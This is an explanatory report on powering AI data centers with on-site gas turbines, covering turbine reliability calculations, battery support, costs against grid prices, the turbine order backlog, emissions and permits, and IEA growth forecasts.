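Most developers choose large piston engines or aeroderivative gas turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines. Both start quickly and come in fairly small units, so developers can add them in steps. Where limits on noise and air pollution are strict, some developers use fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it.

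Gas generators have trouble following the load of an AI data center. When thousands of chips start or finish a training step together, the site's power use can jump suddenly. In one documented case, it rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. An aeroderivative turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output from a standstill, and once running, it can change its output by about half its capacity per minute. A 30 MW turbine would therefore need more than a minute and a half to match that jump.

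Batteries can fill the gap. Covering that one jump would take up to 24 MW of battery power but only about 0.3 MWh of energy, because the turbine soon catches up. The IEA expects the capacity of longer-duration batteries at data centers to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to 20–25 GW by 2030.

A battery cannot replace a missing grid connection, however, because something has to charge it. Solar panels can help, but they produce nothing at night, and a data center runs around the clock. In a model by Butt and colleagues, even USD 100 million of panels and batteries barely reduced the grid connection that a steady load needed. Smaller batteries were enough when some computing could be delayed. With a budget of USD 10 million, letting 5% of the load wait for an hour cut the battery from 15.3 to 4.9 MWh and still slightly lowered the connection needed.

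Small nuclear reactors will come too late to supply power while developers wait for a grid connection. Data center companies have signed preliminary purchase agreements for 45 GW of them, but the IEA does not expect the first to operate until around 2030.

### Why a site without the grid needs spare units

A data center typically aims to have power for at least 99.999% of the year, which allows about five minutes without it. Gas turbines are available only 85–95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance. An isolated site therefore needs its own backup, whereas on the grid hundreds of other power plants cover for one that stops.

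Suppose a data center needs 1 GW at all times and buys 200 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. Five turbines are enough when they all work, but the chance of that is only $0.95^5$, or 77%. If the site owns $n$ turbines that fail independently, the share of the year in which fewer than five are working is

$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.95^k\, 0.05^{\,n-k}$$

| Turbines | Total capacity (GW) | Time without full power, per year |
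|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1,982 hours |
| 6 | 1.2 | 287 hours |
| 7 | 1.4 | 33 hours |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.3 hours |
| 9 | 1.8 | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 minutes |

Eight turbines come close to the reliability of an ordinary grid. This fits the IEA's finding that a 1 GW site needs roughly 1.3–1.7 GW of turbines, or more. Reaching 99.999% reliability with turbines alone would take ten, so a developer may prefer to install eight and cover the remaining hours with batteries and diesel generators. If each turbine were available only 85% of the time, the site would need 11 to match the reliability of eight turbines with higher availability.

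Smaller turbines need less spare capacity because each failure removes less power. Twenty-six turbines of 50 MW, or 1.3 GW in total, would leave the site short of power for only about two hours a year. But small turbines cost more per kilowatt, at USD 2,500 for a 50 MW turbine against USD 1,650 for a 200 MW one, according to the IEA. At those prices, the 26 small turbines would cost USD 3.25 billion and the eight large ones USD 2.64 billion.

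The calculation assumes that turbines break down independently, but a single pipeline failure can stop them all. If the gas supply failed for ten hours once a decade, the site would lose an average of one hour a year however many turbines it had. It would need a second fuel stored on site to avoid this. On the other hand, operators can stagger maintenance, and a site that does not always need its full 1 GW can manage with fewer turbines.

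### Is on-site power worth the price?

On-site power is expensive because customers pay for spare turbines that seldom run. The IEA estimates a full cost of USD 180–220 per megawatt-hour in the United States if turbines are available 85% of the time. Fuel accounts for about USD 34 of that, at a gas price of USD 4 per million British thermal units and an efficiency of 40%. More reliable turbines lower the cost, but it remains above what large industrial customers pay for grid power in much of the country. In Texas and Louisiana, they can pay as little as USD 60 per megawatt-hour.

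In Europe, gas cost about three times as much in 2025. On-site power there would cost USD 190–300 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average industrial grid price of USD 150, which helps explain why so few European developers have chosen it.

An American developer may still find the expense worthwhile. A 1 GW site running at 70% of its capacity uses about 6.1 million megawatt-hours a year. Paying USD 120–160 more per megawatt-hour would add USD 0.7–1.0 billion a year, about a fifth to a third of the yearly cost of leaving the finished data center idle. The expense is harder to justify for a developer who has not yet bought the chips, and it is not justified if the turbines take as long to arrive as the grid connection.

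For most sites, using on-site turbines until the grid connection arrives also works better than staying off the grid permanently. Once the site is connected, the owner can keep the turbines as backup or run them during the cuts that come with an interruptible connection. The IEA finds that most data centers prefer to connect to the grid.

### The turbine queue

Developers can avoid the grid queue by generating power on site, but they may then have to wait for gas turbines. Worldwide turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, to their highest level in 25 years. American buyers ordered about 54 GW and the rest of the world accounted for nearly 60% of the market, which implies a total of around 135 GW. The leading manufacturers can make only 50–60 GW a year, so the 2025 orders equal more than two years of their production. Waits have reached five years or more.

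Data centers account for only part of the 70% rise in gas turbine orders. The IEA's figure covers turbines for all purposes, although Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* presents it as growth in orders to power data centers. The IEA linked about 10% of the American orders directly to data centers, or about 5 GW, which is 4% of the world total. Another 24 GW was for states where data centers use a lot of power or are growing fast. Many of those turbines will probably go to utilities, so a developer who buys turbines for its own site competes with the utilities that would supply it through the grid.

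Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously after years of weak orders. GE Vernova plans to raise its annual capacity from 20 GW in mid-2026 to 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens Energy from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW by 2028–2030. Together they would then produce about 54 GW a year, only 40% of the 2025 orders. Makers of smaller equipment have bolder plans. Caterpillar plans to increase turbine production by 250% by 2030, and Boom Supersonic, better known for its planned passenger jet, aims to build 2 GW a year by 2028.

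The long wait also makes it harder to build in stages. A data center may need only a third of its power in the first year, but its developer might have to order all the turbines at the start to be sure of getting them.

Gas supply can be the next obstacle. Generators that are 40% efficient burn gas at a rate of 2.5 GW to supply a data center with 1 GW of electricity. The IEA warns that pipelines in some regions lack the capacity, and a new pipeline, like a power line, needs land and permits.

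### Air permits, emissions and neighbors

Gas turbines and engines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, so large on-site plants generally need an air permit. Spare units can complicate the application because American regulators usually consider the most a plant could emit, unless its owner accepts binding limits on how much it runs. A site with 1.6 GW of turbines may therefore have to agree never to run them all at once. Most of the large AI sites are close to cities, where more people breathe the exhaust and the air may already be polluted.

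A 1 GW data center running at 70% of capacity on gas turbines with 40% efficiency would emit about 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A modern combined-cycle plant on the grid, which also uses the turbine's waste heat, would emit about a third less for the same electricity. The IEA expects on-site gas to serve 9–20 GW of demand by 2030. If all of that demand ran at 70% of capacity on turbines with 40% efficiency, emissions would be roughly 28–61 million tonnes a year. The IEA forecasts emissions of about 350 million tonnes for all data centers in 2035.

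Local opposition can stop a data center project even when its power supply is secured. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth USD 98 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by the IEA. Residents worry about electricity bills as well as the environment. An on-site plant may ease the concern about bills, because the data center relies less on the shared grid, but it also puts a power plant in the neighborhood.

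### Grid, equipment, labor or consent?

Public evidence rarely identifies a single cause for a delay, and few of the documented cases from 2026 name the project. The available cases still point to several different limits:

| Case | What happened | Most likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, 2024–2025 | The site ran on turbines until a grid connection arrived | Grid |
| Microsoft's planned site in Essex, England | The company dropped it after delays in securing power | Grid |
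| Alberta | The operator capped new data centers at 1.2 GW | Grid and power supply |
| 20 projects in the United States, 2025 | Opponents blocked or delayed them | Local consent |
| On-site gas plants in the United States, February 2026 | Construction had not started on three-quarters of the tracked capacity | Unclear (equipment, permits or money) |
| China, 2025 | Developers cancelled many projects as officials warned of overinvestment | Probably demand or money |

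Labor is the hardest to assess, because a shortage of electricians usually delays a project and raises its cost without stopping it. Martucci reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of planned data center capacity to come online. Some of the planned projects were speculative from the start, so the grid would not be responsible for the whole shortfall.

Chips may be the tightest limit for the industry as a whole. Makers of the special fast memory that AI servers need can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of servers a year through 2027, and a new memory factory takes about two years to open. Even if every planned data center had a grid connection now, companies could not fill them all with servers.

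### Has data center growth slowed?

Data center growth has not slowed so far. They used 17% more electricity in 2025, reaching 485 TWh, while total world demand grew by 3%. Consumption at AI-focused data centers rose by 50%. The large American AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite tripled their capacity in 18 months, to more than 6 GW. Five technology companies invested over USD 400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centers, and planned to spend about 75% more in 2026. The IEA's mid-year update, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, still lists data centers among the main sources of rising demand in 2026.

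The IEA expects data centers to use about 950 TWh in 2030, almost the same as it forecast in 2025. That implies growth of about 14% a year from 2025, a little slower than in 2025, but it adds more demand each year. Bottlenecks have mainly made faster growth less likely. The IEA's most optimistic scenario, which assumes that companies can overcome shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections, is now closer to the central forecast in the years before 2030.

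Data center capacity can still grow rapidly worldwide when one-fifth of new capacity is delayed, because a company can often install its chips somewhere else. The IEA's forecast reflects this to some extent, since it starts from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, not the number of sites with a grid connection. A region with a full grid can therefore lose data centers without visibly changing the world total. The forecast would be too high if so many regions ran short of power at once that companies had nowhere to put the servers.
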